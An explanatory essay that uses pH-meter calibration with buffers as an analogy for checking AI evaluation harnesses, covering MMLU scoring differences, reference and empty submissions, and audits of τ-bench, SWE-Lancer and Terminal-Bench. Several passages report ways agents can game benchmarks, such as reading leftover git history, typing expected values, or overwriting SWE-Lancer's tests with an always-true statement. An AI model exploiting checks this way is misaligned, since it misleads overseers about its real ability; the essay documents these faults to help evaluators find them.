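# Calibrating AI evaluation harnesses against known references: what pH meters teach and where the analogy fails

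## How two buffers calibrate a pH meter

Calibrating a measuring instrument means testing it on references whose values are already known and using the readings to work out how to convert later readings into results. Before using a pH meter, which measures how acidic a liquid is, a technician dips its probe into two solutions of known pH. An evaluation harness, the software that tests AI models, also needs calibrating. It gives a model its tasks, tools and limits, collects the model's output and computes a score, and a fault anywhere in the harness can change the score even when the model stays the same. People who run harnesses also have possible references, such as a scripted solution that should pass, answers that experts have already marked, or an old model with a recorded score. Whether these can calibrate a harness the way two solutions calibrate a pH meter depends on how the solutions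 work, which a simple numerical example can show.

### What the meter measures

Acidity comes from hydrogen ions, and pH puts their activity on a logarithmic scale:

pH = −log₁₀ a(H⁺)

Activity, written a(H⁺), is the concentration of hydrogen ions corrected for the way ions in the solution interact. In dilute water, activity and concentration are nearly equal, but in seawater they can differ a good deal. Because pH is the negative logarithm of activity, a lower pH means a more acidic solution, and each unit of pH is a tenfold change in activity. Pure water at 25 °C has a pH of 7.00. Unpolluted rivers mostly lie between 6.5 and 8.5, and the extremes in nature are −3.6 in mine water and 12.5 in mud volcanoes on the sea floor, according to the US Geological Survey's official field method, *Measurement of pH* (2021).

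A buffer is a solution that keeps its pH almost constant when a little acid, alkali or water gets into it. This makes it a good reference, because a wet probe carries a few drops into every beaker. About ten grams of the salt potassium hydrogen phthalate, made up to a litre with water, gives a buffer of pH 4.005 at 25 °C. A mixture of two phosphate salts gives 6.865. *Measurement of pH. Definition, Standards, and Procedures* (Buck, Rondinini and colleagues, 2002) includes both among the standards it recommends on behalf of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry. Diluting the phthalate buffer to half strength shifts its pH by only about 0.05. Temperature affects some buffers more than others (the phosphate mixture goes from 6.984 at 0 °C to 6.833 at 50 °C), so the technician looks up the value for the current temperature. The technician takes the number on the bottle as given,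 and it traces back to a more exact method at a national measurement institute.

The probe holds two electrodes. The glass electrode ends in a thin bulb filled with a solution of fixed pH, typically 7. When the bulb goes into a sample, hydrogen ions trade places with sodium ions in the wet surface layer of the glass until the exchange reaches equilibrium, and a small voltage appears across the glass. The reference electrode keeps a steady potential in any sample, and a porous plug connects it to the liquid and closes the circuit. The meter is a sensitive voltmeter that measures the voltage between the two electrodes.

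The Nernst equation, a standard result of electrochemistry, predicts how that difference depends on the sample. Every tenfold change in hydrogen ion activity adds or removes the same number of millivolts. Since pH is already a logarithm, the voltage falls along a straight line when plotted against it:

E = E° − k · pH, where k = (RT/F) · ln 10

Here E° is the line's voltage at pH 0, R is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature and F is Faraday's constant, the charge on one mole of electrons. At 25 °C, k is 59.16 mV per pH unit. By the formula in the United States Pharmacopeia's chapter *791 pH*, k rises by about 0.2 mV per degree, so in theory an electrode gives 57.2 mV per pH unit at 15 °C and 61.1 mV at 35 °C.

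A real electrode's response is close to a straight line in the middle of the pH scale but departs from it towards the ends. Above about pH 11, hydrogen ions are so scarce that the glass also responds to sodium ions, and the meter reads low. Even in the middle, the line is often slightly flatter than theory predicts.

### Two voltages and a straight line

A straight line has two unknowns. One is the offset, the reading at some fixed point, and the other is the slope, the change in reading per unit of pH. Two buffers settle both. Call the buffers S1 and S2 and the sample X, and let E be the voltage the technician reads in each. Buck and colleagues give the practical slope k′ as

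k′ = [E(S1) − E(S2)] / [pH(S2) − pH(S1)]

and the pH of the sample as

pH(X) = pH(S1) − [E(X) − E(S1)] / k′

The slope equation divides the voltage drop between the buffers by their pH difference. The sample equation gives the pH at which the line through the known point S1 reaches the sample's voltage.

Suppose that at 25 °C the probe gives 172.0 mV in the phthalate buffer (pH 4.005) and 7.55 mV in the phosphate buffer (pH 6.865). The voltages differ by 164.45 mV and the pH values by 2.860, so k′ = 164.45 / 2.860 = 57.5 mV per pH unit. The technician rinses the probe, puts it in the sample and reads 80.0 mV. That is 92.0 mV below the phthalate reading, and 92.0 / 57.5 = 1.600, so the sample's pH is 4.005 + 1.600 = 5.605. Starting from the phosphate buffer gives the same pH, because the calibration line is drawn through both buffer points.

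The measured slope is 97.2% of the theoretical one, and ignoring that gap changes the reported pH. A technician who had only the phthalate buffer and assumed the theoretical slope would divide 92.0 by 59.16, add the result to the buffer's pH, and report 5.560. A technician who had only the phosphate buffer would report 5.640. These results differ by 0.08 for the same probe and sample, and neither technician would have any sign of an error.

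### One buffer, two, or five

The error from an assumed slope grows with the difference in pH between the sample and the buffer. Buck and colleagues put the practical slope at up to 5% below the theoretical value. For a sample five pH units from the buffer, a 5% shortfall causes an error of 0.25. They double the standard uncertainty to get an expanded uncertainty of 0.5, which means the true value should lie within 0.5 of the result about 95% of the time. At three units, the expanded uncertainty is 0.3. The error is small when the sample is very close to the buffer, and one buffer is enough for some rough purposes.

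| Calibration | What the buffers settle | Target uncertainty in the sample's pH |
|---|---|---|
| One buffer, sample 3 units away | Offset only, with an assumed slope | 0.3 |
| Two buffers, one on each side of the sample | Offset and slope | 0.02–0.03 |
| Up to five buffers | Offset and slope, by a best fit | 0.01–0.03 |

Buck and colleagues warn that these figures are not directly comparable, because the procedures use different numbers of measurements. Still, adding a second buffer cuts the uncertainty by a factor of about ten for a sample whose pH is far from the first buffer's, and adding three more may not reduce it further.

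With more than two buffers, the technician fits the line E = E° − k′ · pH to all the readings by linear regression. The fit also gives the uncertainty of the slope and offset. Two readings can't provide this because a line always passes exactly through both. The statistical gain from using more than five buffers is insignificant. The method only works where the response is linear. Where it curves, two buffers close to the sample give a better calibration than five spread along the scale.

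Most of the remaining 0.02 comes from the liquid junction potential, a small voltage at the porous plug that varies with the composition of the solution outside it. Buck and colleagues give an example with buffers at pH 4.01 and 7.4, where the expanded uncertainty is 0.021. Before the doubling that produces this figure, the junction potential contributes 0.010, the buffer value 0.003, the slope about 0.002, and the voltage reading almost nothing. A better voltmeter or a more exact buffer would therefore barely reduce the uncertainty.

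Choosing two buffers whose values lie on either side of the expected result is called bracketing. USGS likewise prefers interpolation between buffers to extrapolation beyond them, and a little algebra shows why. Let f be the fraction of the way from S1 to S2 at which the sample's voltage falls:

f = [E(S1) − E(X)] / [E(S1) − E(S2)]

The two calibration equations then combine into

pH(X) = (1 − f) · pH(S1) + f · pH(S2)

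When the sample's pH is between those of the two buffers, f lies between 0 and 1. The result is then a weighted average of two known values, and only part of an error in either one carries through. For the sample above, f is 0.56, so if the phosphate buffer were wrong by 0.1, the result would be wrong by about 0.06. For a sample at pH 10 with the same two buffers, the weights become −1.1 and 2.1, and the same error in the phosphate buffer throws the result off by about 0.2, even though the calculation still gives three decimals.

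Buck and colleagues say that a wider pair of bracketing buffers is sometimes better than the nearest available buffer above the sample's pH and the nearest below, which is what many people take bracketing to mean. With a narrow pair, the calibration line stays closer to the electrode's response where that response curves, but small errors in the two voltages cause a larger relative error in the slope.

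### Drift, and what the slope reveals about the probe

A calibration describes the probe at the time the technician dipped it in the buffers. An instrument drifts when its reading for an unchanged object changes over time, and a pH probe can drift in several ways.

An electrode's offset and slope may both change as it ages, and USGS estimates that a field electrode typically lasts 12 to 18 months. The response also depends partly on what the electrode has been in before. The porous plug, or junction, can clog with salt crystals, iron compounds from mine water or silica from hot springs. According to *Ensuring Accurate pH Measurements*, a guide from Inorganic Ventures, which sells buffers, a clogged plug is the most common cause of drift. Sample liquid can also seep in through the plug and contaminate the solution in the reference electrode, which moves the zero point. Stirring can affect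 the voltage too.

Temperature affects a pH measurement in two ways. It changes the slope of the electrode, which most modern meters correct for automatically. It also changes the actual pH of each solution, including the buffers, by an amount that depends on the solution. As USP notes, the automatic correction covers only the electrode's output. Some meters also use a table of standard buffer values to account for the change in the buffers. The change in the sample needs no correction because its pH really is different at that temperature.

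The slope has a known theoretical value, so measuring it also tests the probe. USGS expects 95 to 101% of that value, or 56.2 to 59.8 mV per pH unit at 25 °C. If the slope is outside that range, USGS staff flush and refill the electrode, and they do not use it if the slope is still out of range afterwards. The offset provides a second test. Most electrodes should read close to 0 mV in a sample of pH 7, because the solution inside the bulb is also pH 7. The probe in the worked example would read about −0.2 mV there, so it passes both tests. USGS requires its staff to log the slope and zero point so that they can spot a gradual decline before the probe fails.

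Other laboratories set different limits. For drug testing in the United States, Inorganic Ventures gives the limits as a slope of 90 to 105% of theory and an offset within ±30 mV, which is worth about half a pH unit. An electrode with a slope of 93% passes there but fails at USGS. Both limits are judgments about how far from theory a probe may be before its owner stops trusting it. Judgment is needed because a low slope is not in itself an error, since the two-point equations allow for it. But a low slope tends to accompany problems such as a worn bulb or a dirty plug, and it is likely to be different again next week.

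The slope test also can't separate errors in the probe from errors in the buffers. If contamination had lowered the phosphate buffer in the worked example from 6.865 to 6.765, with the label unchanged, the probe would read 13.3 mV in it and the slope would be 55.5 mV, or 93.8% of theory. A USGS technician would stop there and might well blame the probe. If the buffer had instead risen to 6.965, the probe would read 1.8 mV and the slope would be 59.5 mV, or 100.6% of theory. The bad buffer would make an ordinary probe look nearly perfect, so the calibration would pass and the sample would read 5.55 instead of 5.605.

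### Calibration, adjustment and verification

In everyday speech, "calibrating the meter" covers everything from dipping the probe to approving the result. Metrology, the science of measurement, has separate terms for the parts of this process. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* gives the standard definitions, and its third edition (2012) is available from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). A draft of the fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), went to a vote between April and July 2026 and keeps the separate entries.

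The Vocabulary defines calibration as two steps. The first establishes how the instrument's readings correspond to the values of the standards, with an uncertainty on both. The second uses that correspondence to build a relation for converting later readings into results. Recording 172.0 mV for pH 4.005 and 7.55 mV for pH 6.865 is the first step, and deriving the formula with k′ = 57.5 is the second. People often stop at the first step and call that calibration. Neither step changes the probe or the meter, and a technician could take the readings with a plain voltmeter and work out the formula on paper.

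Adjustment, unlike calibration, changes the measuring system so that it gives prescribed readings for given values, as when someone turns an offset control until the display shows 4.00 in the phthalate buffer. A modern meter computes the slope and offset itself and stores them for its display, so one button press both calibrates and adjusts it, which is probably why people confuse the two terms. The Vocabulary distinguishes them. Calibration has to come first because it shows how much to adjust, and the system usually needs calibrating again afterwards because the adjustment has changed the relation that the calibration established.

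Verification is the "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements", and its outcome is a pass or a fail. Comparing the slope with the 95 to 101% range is a verification. So is a check that Inorganic Ventures describes for drug laboratories. After calibrating, the technician measures a third buffer, with a pH between the other two, and the reading must be within 0.05 of its known value. Because the third buffer wasn't used to draw the line, its reading can show that the line is wrong, but the check catches only errors that push the reading outside the limit. With the phosphate buffer that had risen by 0.1, a sound check buffer halfway between the other two would read 0.048 too low and still pass.

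A technician can calibrate a bad probe. If its slope is 80% of the theoretical value, the equations give k′ = 47.3, which can still be used to convert voltages to pH. To decide whether to take the probe out of service, the technician has to verify it against a limit. Verification does not correct readings, so a check buffer reading within ±0.05 does not make the next result more accurate.

A technician who adjusts the offset before recording the first buffer readings corrects the meter for later measurements but loses the evidence of how far it had drifted since the last calibration. Without that evidence, the laboratory can't judge how wrong the results in between may have been.

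## What corresponds to the meter, the buffer and the sample in an AI evaluation

In an AI evaluation, the harness corresponds to the meter and the model under test to the sample. It is less obvious what corresponds to the buffer. All three are software or text, so they are easier to mix up than the separate objects on a laboratory bench. A dispute in 2023 shows what happens when an evaluation has no equivalent of the buffer.

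### Three harnesses and one model

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In 2023 the company Hugging Face published a ranking of open AI models that included their MMLU scores. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes running eight models through three programs that all produce an "MMLU score". The programs were the benchmark creators' original code, which the LLaMA team had adapted; Stanford's HELM; and the harness of the non-profit EleutherAI, which the ranking used.

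| Model | Original code (%) | HELM (%) | EleutherAI harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

The prompts differed only in small ways, such as whether the word "Choices" came before the options, but the scoring rules differed more. The original code compared the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable letter as the answer. HELM used the model's most probable continuation, so the model got no credit if some other word was more probable than the four letters. The EleutherAI harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it.

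The gap between harnesses varies by model, so a fixed offset can't correct it. LLaMA-65B scores about 15 points lower on the EleutherAI harness than on HELM, while GPT-NeoX-20B scores about 8 points higher. Adding a slope isn't enough either. A straight line through the two harnesses' scores for LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-65B predicts 45.6 for Falcon-40B on the EleutherAI harness, but the actual score is 52.7. One likely reason, described by a user on a Hugging Face forum, is a fault in how the harness split text into tokens, the units a model reads, which put LLaMA models in particular at a disadvantage.

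Contributors then changed the EleutherAI harness to match the original code. In metrology this is an adjustment, but they had no reference for it, because nobody had anything whose correct MMLU score was known in advance. The close agreement between HELM and the original code therefore could not show that either was right. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes a later attempt at consistency that used the same prompts for every model except Claude. That makes the scores easier to compare, but it doesn't supply a known value. The problem also extends beyond MMLU. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* counts more than two dozen harnesses and reports that scores for nominally identical evaluations differ by as much as 20 percentage points.

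### From prompt to score

A harness has several parts between the question and the final score, and each can go wrong in its own way.

The harness first wraps each item in a fixed text called a prompt template, often with a few solved examples in front. In *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, a Hugging Face forum thread, the engineer who implemented MMLU for the LLaMA paper explained that some prompts with five examples were too long. The program cut off the beginning of these prompts, so the score depended partly on how much text the model could take in. Cutting off the end would have been worse, because the question is there.

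The harness sends the prompt and sampling settings to the model over a connection, either to a provider's servers or to a program on a local machine. One such setting is the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, reran several HELM benchmarks and found that the official records for Pythia, an open model, held only empty responses on one reasoning test, all scored zero. In the rerun, the model produced text and scored low but above zero. A reader could not have told from the official score whether the connection had returned no text or the model was weak. Published results seldom help, because on average across 31 reporting formats, 23% of records give the temperature and 27% name the platform that ran the model.

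Many evaluations now test agents, models that act through tools, usually in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment that the harness sets up for the task. The team behind Harbor, a framework for running such evaluations, audited difficult tasks from more than 30 benchmarks in 2026 and rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In one, a background service never triggered the events that the task needed, so every attempt timed out. The agent program also affects results. Harbor's team ran each model with both Terminus-2, Harbor's own text-only agent program, and one that can read images. In twelve of the thirteen cases where a model solved an image task with only one of the two programs, it used the one that can read images. Sandbox faults can also raise scores. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes tests in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by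 reading the git history (a log of code changes) left over from earlier attempts.

A model can fail a task only because it ran out of time or tokens. In Harbor's audited benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Gemini ran out of time on about 11% of tasks, and models with downloadable weights on 31 to 46%. The slower models took no more steps, but each step took longer. A score under a time limit therefore partly measures the speed of the servers running the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Best Practices for Evaluations* advises having a capable model attempt the task first, to see how many turns, tokens and seconds it takes.

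The harness has to find the answer in the model's response. In one example from the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, a widely used harness, the prompt asks for a last line beginning "ANSWER:" and the program searches for that pattern. If it finds no match, it marks the item incorrect, even if the right answer appears on the line above.

The grader then decides whether the extracted answer is right, and it can be too strict or too lenient. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. One grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". An Anthropic researcher found this and other faults. After the team fixed them and switched to a less restrictive agent program, the score rose to 95%. Several things changed at once, so the 53-point rise doesn't measure grading error alone. Harbor's audit found the opposite fault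 in another benchmark, where an agent could pass a task by typing in the expected value without doing the computation. When a model does the grading, Inspect by default uses the model under test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) advises against this because models tend to favour their own output.

Aggregation turns the grades into a score, and even this simple step can go wrong. The UK AI Security Institute warns that Inspect counts a grade of "pass" as 0.0 unless the user specifies how to convert it. Two correct calculations can also give different numbers. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 42% chance of succeeding all three times, and people report both kinds of figure. In *MMLU reproducibility issue*, the user ykoreeda (2023) averaged the subject scores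 and did not get the MMLU number published on the Hugging Face ranking.

### Why a question with a known answer is not a buffer

A buffer is useful because the technician knows what the meter should read when the probe is in it. The buffer takes the place of the sample, so any discrepancy must come from the meter, the probe or the buffer itself. A benchmark question does not work this way, even though experts have established its answer, much as a chemist has established the buffer's pH. The evaluator knows what a correct response would be but not whether the model will produce it, and so does not know what score the harness should report. If the response is marked wrong, either the model or the harness may be at fault.

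The question and its answer key are part of the instrument, like the solution of known pH sealed inside a pH probe's bulb. The probe needs that solution to work, but showing that the solution is correct does not calibrate the probe.

Suppose an evaluation has 100 arithmetic items, 60 with positive answers and 40 with negative ones, and its answer key has no errors. The extractor drops minus signs, so it reads "−12" as "12". A model answers 54 of the positive items and 36 of the negative ones correctly, so its true score is 90%. The harness marks all 36 correct negative answers wrong and reports 54%. Rechecking the key won't reveal the fault, because the fault is in the extractor.

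Suppose we replace the model with a script that submits the correct answer to every item, and the harness reports 60% instead of 100%. We can tell that the harness is broken without knowing anything about the model. A script that submits nothing scores 0%, as it should, so only the first script exposes the fault.

Treating 0 and 60 as two buffer readings and dividing later scores by 0.6 gives the true score only for models that are equally good at positive and negative items. It works for this model, where 54 / 0.6 = 90. A second model that solves all 60 positive items and 30 of the negative ones also has a true score of 90%, but the harness reports 60%, which the formula turns into 100%. The evaluator should therefore repair the extractor instead of rescaling the scores.

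With agents, the evaluator also has to decide whether the sample includes the scaffold, the program that passes the model's commands to the tools and the results back. As Anthropic points out, a test of an agent measures the scaffold and the model together. In Harbor's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 20 tasks with OpenAI's own scaffold and 17 with Terminus-2, but only 11 tasks were in both sets. Some of that difference is chance, since a model may fail on a second attempt at a task it has solved. The scaffold is part of the sample if the claim is about a coding product that includes it, but part of the meter if the claim is about the model alone, in which case a calibration should cover it.

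### What can take the model's place

A scripted submission is the simplest reference. Harbor's version is the Oracle agent, which copies a task's stored solution into the sandbox and runs it. According to Harbor, a successful Oracle run on the benchmark Terminal-Bench shows that the software is correctly installed. An agent that does nothing should normally fail. Harbor's *Core Concepts* notes that neither agent needs access to a model, which makes them cheap to run but leaves the model connection untested. A script can also take the model's place at the other end of that connection. 0DIN's *Mock LLM* is a small server that returns prepared responses to a security scanner. In one mode every response is safe, so every test should pass.

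Labelled answers are responses that people have already marked right or wrong. The evaluator runs them through the grader and compares the grader's decisions with those marks to calculate its error rates. Harbor can regrade recorded attempts without running the agent again, so the same recordings can test several versions of a grader.

A frozen reference model has fixed weights, fixed settings and a recorded score. The evaluator reruns it to see whether the score has changed. Of the three references, only this model goes through the whole harness in the same way as the model under test.

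| Part of the harness | Scripted submission | Labelled answers | Frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | Untested | Untested | Exercised |
| Model connection and sampling settings | Untested, unless the script replaces the model's server | Untested | Exercised |
| Tools and sandbox | Sandbox exercised; the model's tools often bypassed | Untested | Exercised |
| Time and token limits | Only the solution's own running time | Untested | Exercised at that model's speed |
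| Answer extraction | Only if the script writes a full response | Only if the set holds full responses | Exercised |
| Grader | Exercised on a few known cases | Exercised on right and wrong answers | Exercised on that model's answers |
| Aggregation | Exercised | Usually untested | Exercised |

A check can exercise a part of the harness without finding its faults. If the script in the arithmetic example passed its answers straight to the grader, it would score 100% and miss the broken extractor. A script that writes "-12" with a hyphen would also miss an extractor that fails only on the longer minus sign that some models print. The frozen model has a different weakness because its recorded score came from a harness. If the extractor was already dropping minus signs when that score was recorded, the rerun would reproduce the wrong score exactly, and the check would pass.

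### Three other meanings of calibration

Machine-learning researchers most often use "calibration" for the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, define it, a model is calibrated if a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. One that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts N answers into groups by confidence:

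ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m. This kind of calibration is a property of the model, which is the sample in the analogy, but measuring it requires a working harness. If the first model in the arithmetic example stated 90% confidence in every answer, its true calibration error would be zero. The harness that drops minus signs would measure its accuracy as 54% and its calibration error as 0.36, making the model look badly overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration score in the reports for nine recent model families.

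People who use a model as a grader also call it calibrating the judge when they rewrite its instructions until its verdicts agree with those of human experts. Metrologists call this adjustment, because it changes the instrument. Adjustment can fail. Harbor's team had six reviewers label 200 agent attempts by type of failure, which took about 66 hours, and then tuned a judge's prompt over 14 rounds. Only 6 of the 18 failure types ended up as usable labels, partly because the reviewers disagreed with each other. Even after successful tuning, the evaluator needs to measure the judge's error rates, preferably on answers not used in the tuning.

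In educational testing, calibrating an item means estimating its difficulty on a scale shared with other items. AI researchers have borrowed the method. Batzner and colleagues fitted a statistical model to records of which AI models had solved which items, to estimate item difficulty and AI model ability together. This calibrates the questions inside the instrument. The method relies on the recorded grades being correct, so if an extractor drops minus signs, items with negative answers will come out as very hard.

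## Checking a harness with reference solutions and empty submissions

Running scripted submissions is the closest equivalent to dipping a pH probe in two buffers. For each task, the evaluator runs a reference solution, which the harness should pass, and an empty submission, which it should normally fail. If either result is wrong, the fault must be in the harness, the task or the script.

### Two scripts for every task

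*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists four parts of a Harbor task: an instruction, an environment, tests and a solution. In an ordinary run, Harbor sets up the environment, gives the agent the instruction, then runs the tests on what the agent leaves behind. In a reference run, the Oracle agent replaces that agent, and Harbor tests the result in the same way.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Harbor's *Running Terminal-Bench* gives `harbor run -d terminal-bench@2.0 -a oracle` as an installation test, which runs the reference solutions for all the tasks. To test a real agent, the user replaces "oracle" with the agent's name and adds the name of a model, so most of the software used in the check is also used in the real evaluation.

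The likely cause of a failure depends on who runs the command. The author of a new task usually has a working copy of Harbor, so a failure suggests a problem with the task. A new user assumes the tasks work and will blame the installation, sometimes wrongly, because a task may have stopped working since its release. A technician makes the same mistake by blaming a pH probe for an error caused by a contaminated buffer. If many tasks fail at once, the installation is the more likely cause, because a bad task breaks only itself.

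Abundant AI, which collects tasks in a similar format, runs both scripts automatically on every new one. Each task has four possible outcomes. Its *Task Criteria* lists three common causes of an unexpected result: tests that never ran or didn't fail when they should have, a broken harness, such as one with a missing software package, and a wrong reference solution, which is the hardest to fix.

| Reference solution | Empty submission | What it suggests |
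|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | The expected result: at least one solution works, and the tests require some work |
| Passes | Passes | The tests did not run or check too little, or doing nothing is a correct response |
| Fails | Fails | The solution is wrong, the environment is broken or too small, or the tests reject correct work |
| Fails | Passes | The solution damages something that the tests check, or the harness has swapped pass and fail |

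The harness reports only pass or fail on a single task, so the readings from the reference solution and the empty submission do not give a slope. Under the definitions in the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, this check is verification rather than calibration. A task that fails the check needs attention before anyone uses its results.

Many teams now accept a task only if it passes the check. *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents use written guides, rejects any task whose reference solution fails any test. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes applying both checks to training tasks made automatically from changes to public code. Together with filters for popularity and code quality, the checks reduced about 236,000 code changes, too many to read by hand, to between 30,000 and 60,000 tasks.

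A stored solution that runs directly in the sandbox can bypass the tools a model would use. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) avoids this problem with reference solutions that use only the tools available to agents. Each must earn full marks without a tool error, in 10 to 18 tool calls and within the smallest budget under consideration. This checks the tools and the limits as well as the grader.

### What empty submissions have caught

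The best-known failure at the low end is in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent acts as a customer-service worker. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and can change a database of bookings or orders. The scorer then compares the final database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. For some tasks, it also checks the agent's replies for certain text.

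In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested τ-bench with an agent that does nothing. The agent scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, then a widely used model, had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

The flaw comes from requests that the agent should refuse. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a flight for a refund. The agent should look up the ticket, find that it is non-refundable and decline. The correct final database is therefore the same as the initial one, and the agent's reply doesn't have to contain any particular text, so an agent that never opened the booking also passes. The GPT-4o agent could score lower than an agent that does nothing because it could fail these tasks by making a change it should have refused.

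Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that prints the whole database. It scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks, because the printout contains the required texts, some of which are as short as "4". Repeating the test doesn't help, because a do-nothing agent scores the same 38% regardless of how many attempts are required.

Users of τ-bench have had several fixes since then, but the problem may not be gone. The code repository for Zhu and colleagues' project, *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, includes a patch that stops a do-nothing agent from scoring 38%. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), an empty record of actions still passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks under the benchmark's released scorer. According to *AppSci-Bench* (2026), the successor, τ²-bench, requires an agent to leave the database in the right final state and give the customer any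 facts they need. An empty submission can still pass a task that requires no database changes and no facts.

Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, announced more than 75 task corrections with the next version, *τ³-bench*. The corrections include removing wrong expected actions, clarifying instructions and fixing impossible constraints, but Sierra does not mention empty submissions in its summary. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks. Anyone using a version of τ-bench can check whether empty submissions pass by running the empty agent on that version, which costs almost nothing.

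An empty submission can also expose a fault in the harness that isn't specific to any task. The original τ-bench scorer works out the correct final state by resetting the database and carrying out the reference actions in it, and it never restores the state the agent left. The first score is unaffected because the scorer has already recorded the agent's database. But if a separate harness scores the same session afterwards, it reads the reference solution's database and credits the agent with it. Chen (2026) examined this problem in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*. After Chen replayed the recorded actions of 4,320 sessions on a clean database, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each agent lost between 24 and 34 points, and a different agent came first. An empty submission scored in the same way would have passed the database comparison on tasks that require real work, and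 someone would probably have noticed.

A do-nothing script would have missed a fault in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark OpenAI built from more than 1,400 freelance software jobs worth a million dollars in total. Zhu and colleagues found that its test files sat in a password-protected archive that the agent could reach. The agent could list the archive's contents and overwrite files in it without the password. It could therefore replace the tests with a statement that is always true, such as 1 = 1, and score 100% without completing any job. An empty submission leaves the tests unchanged, so it would have failed as it should. Finding this fault took a third kind of reference, a script written to cheat.

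OpenAI updated the dataset in July 2025. In a note added to *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark*, by Miserendino, Wang and colleagues (2025), the company said that tasks no longer need an internet connection, which had made results vary. It did not mention the test files, so it is unclear whether the flaw was fixed.

Zhu and colleagues drew on faults like these to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its items include whether a benchmark has an automatic solver for all its tasks and whether its authors report the score of a trivial agent. The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found faults in task setup in seven, faults in grading in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten.

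### What reference solutions have caught

One of the ten was OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer's desktop and had no automatic solver. Its graders looked for particular elements on live web pages. When the sites changed, 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks broke, and a leading open-source agent's score on the 46 came out 28 points too low. Rerunning reference solutions every month would probably have revealed this, because they would have started to fail even though the benchmark had not changed.

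Terminal-Bench provides the most detailed evidence. Before releasing version 2.0, its makers tried to cheat the tests and had people and AI models review the tasks. Within months of the release, users had filed more than 50 defect reports. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, then audited all 89 tasks. One AI agent gathered evidence about each task, another looked for defects and proposed repairs, and a third ran the reference solution and challenged the proposal. The maintainers made the final decisions, repaired 28 tasks (31%) and released the result as version 2.1.

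| Defect | Tasks | Share of the 28 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and tests disagree | 16 | 57% | The tests check something the instruction never asks for, or reject valid work |
| Task drift | 12 | 43% | A software package, online service or web page has changed since release |
| Environment | 8 | 29% | Memory, disk space, time or another resource is too small or badly configured |

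The shares add up to more than 100% because some tasks have more than one defect. The release announcement of May 2026 (Terminal-Bench, 2026) reports nine tasks that had drifted because their external dependencies changed, while Buchanan and colleagues' later paper reports 12. Both report eight tasks with resource problems.

Drift is hard to find by reading. The instruction, tests and solution may look exactly as they did on release day, while the package they download has changed. Three cheaper AI auditors often disagreed about which tasks had drifted. Buchanan and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

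κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of tasks on which two auditors agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. One pair agreed on whether a task had any defect for 79 of the 89 tasks, which gives a κ of 0.77. κ was only 0.21 to 0.41 for whether a task had drifted, compared with about 0.6 for each of the other two classes.

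Buchanan and colleagues therefore relied on the reference run to detect drift. Its result does not depend on an auditor's judgement, and a solution that used to pass and now fails is direct evidence of a change. The reference run is still useful when the auditors are stronger than the cheap models. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 agreed on the main defect class with a κ of 0.80, but two auditors can agree and both be wrong. Auditing alone had also failed to find drift reliably in early trials.

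Running a reference solution reveals drift in the harness only if the drift makes that solution fail. Faults that make the grader more lenient may well leave it passing. In a Terminal-Bench task called overfull-hbox, a broken build had left the tests with nothing to compare the agents' work with, and the harness gave credit for wrong output. The pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the build was repaired.

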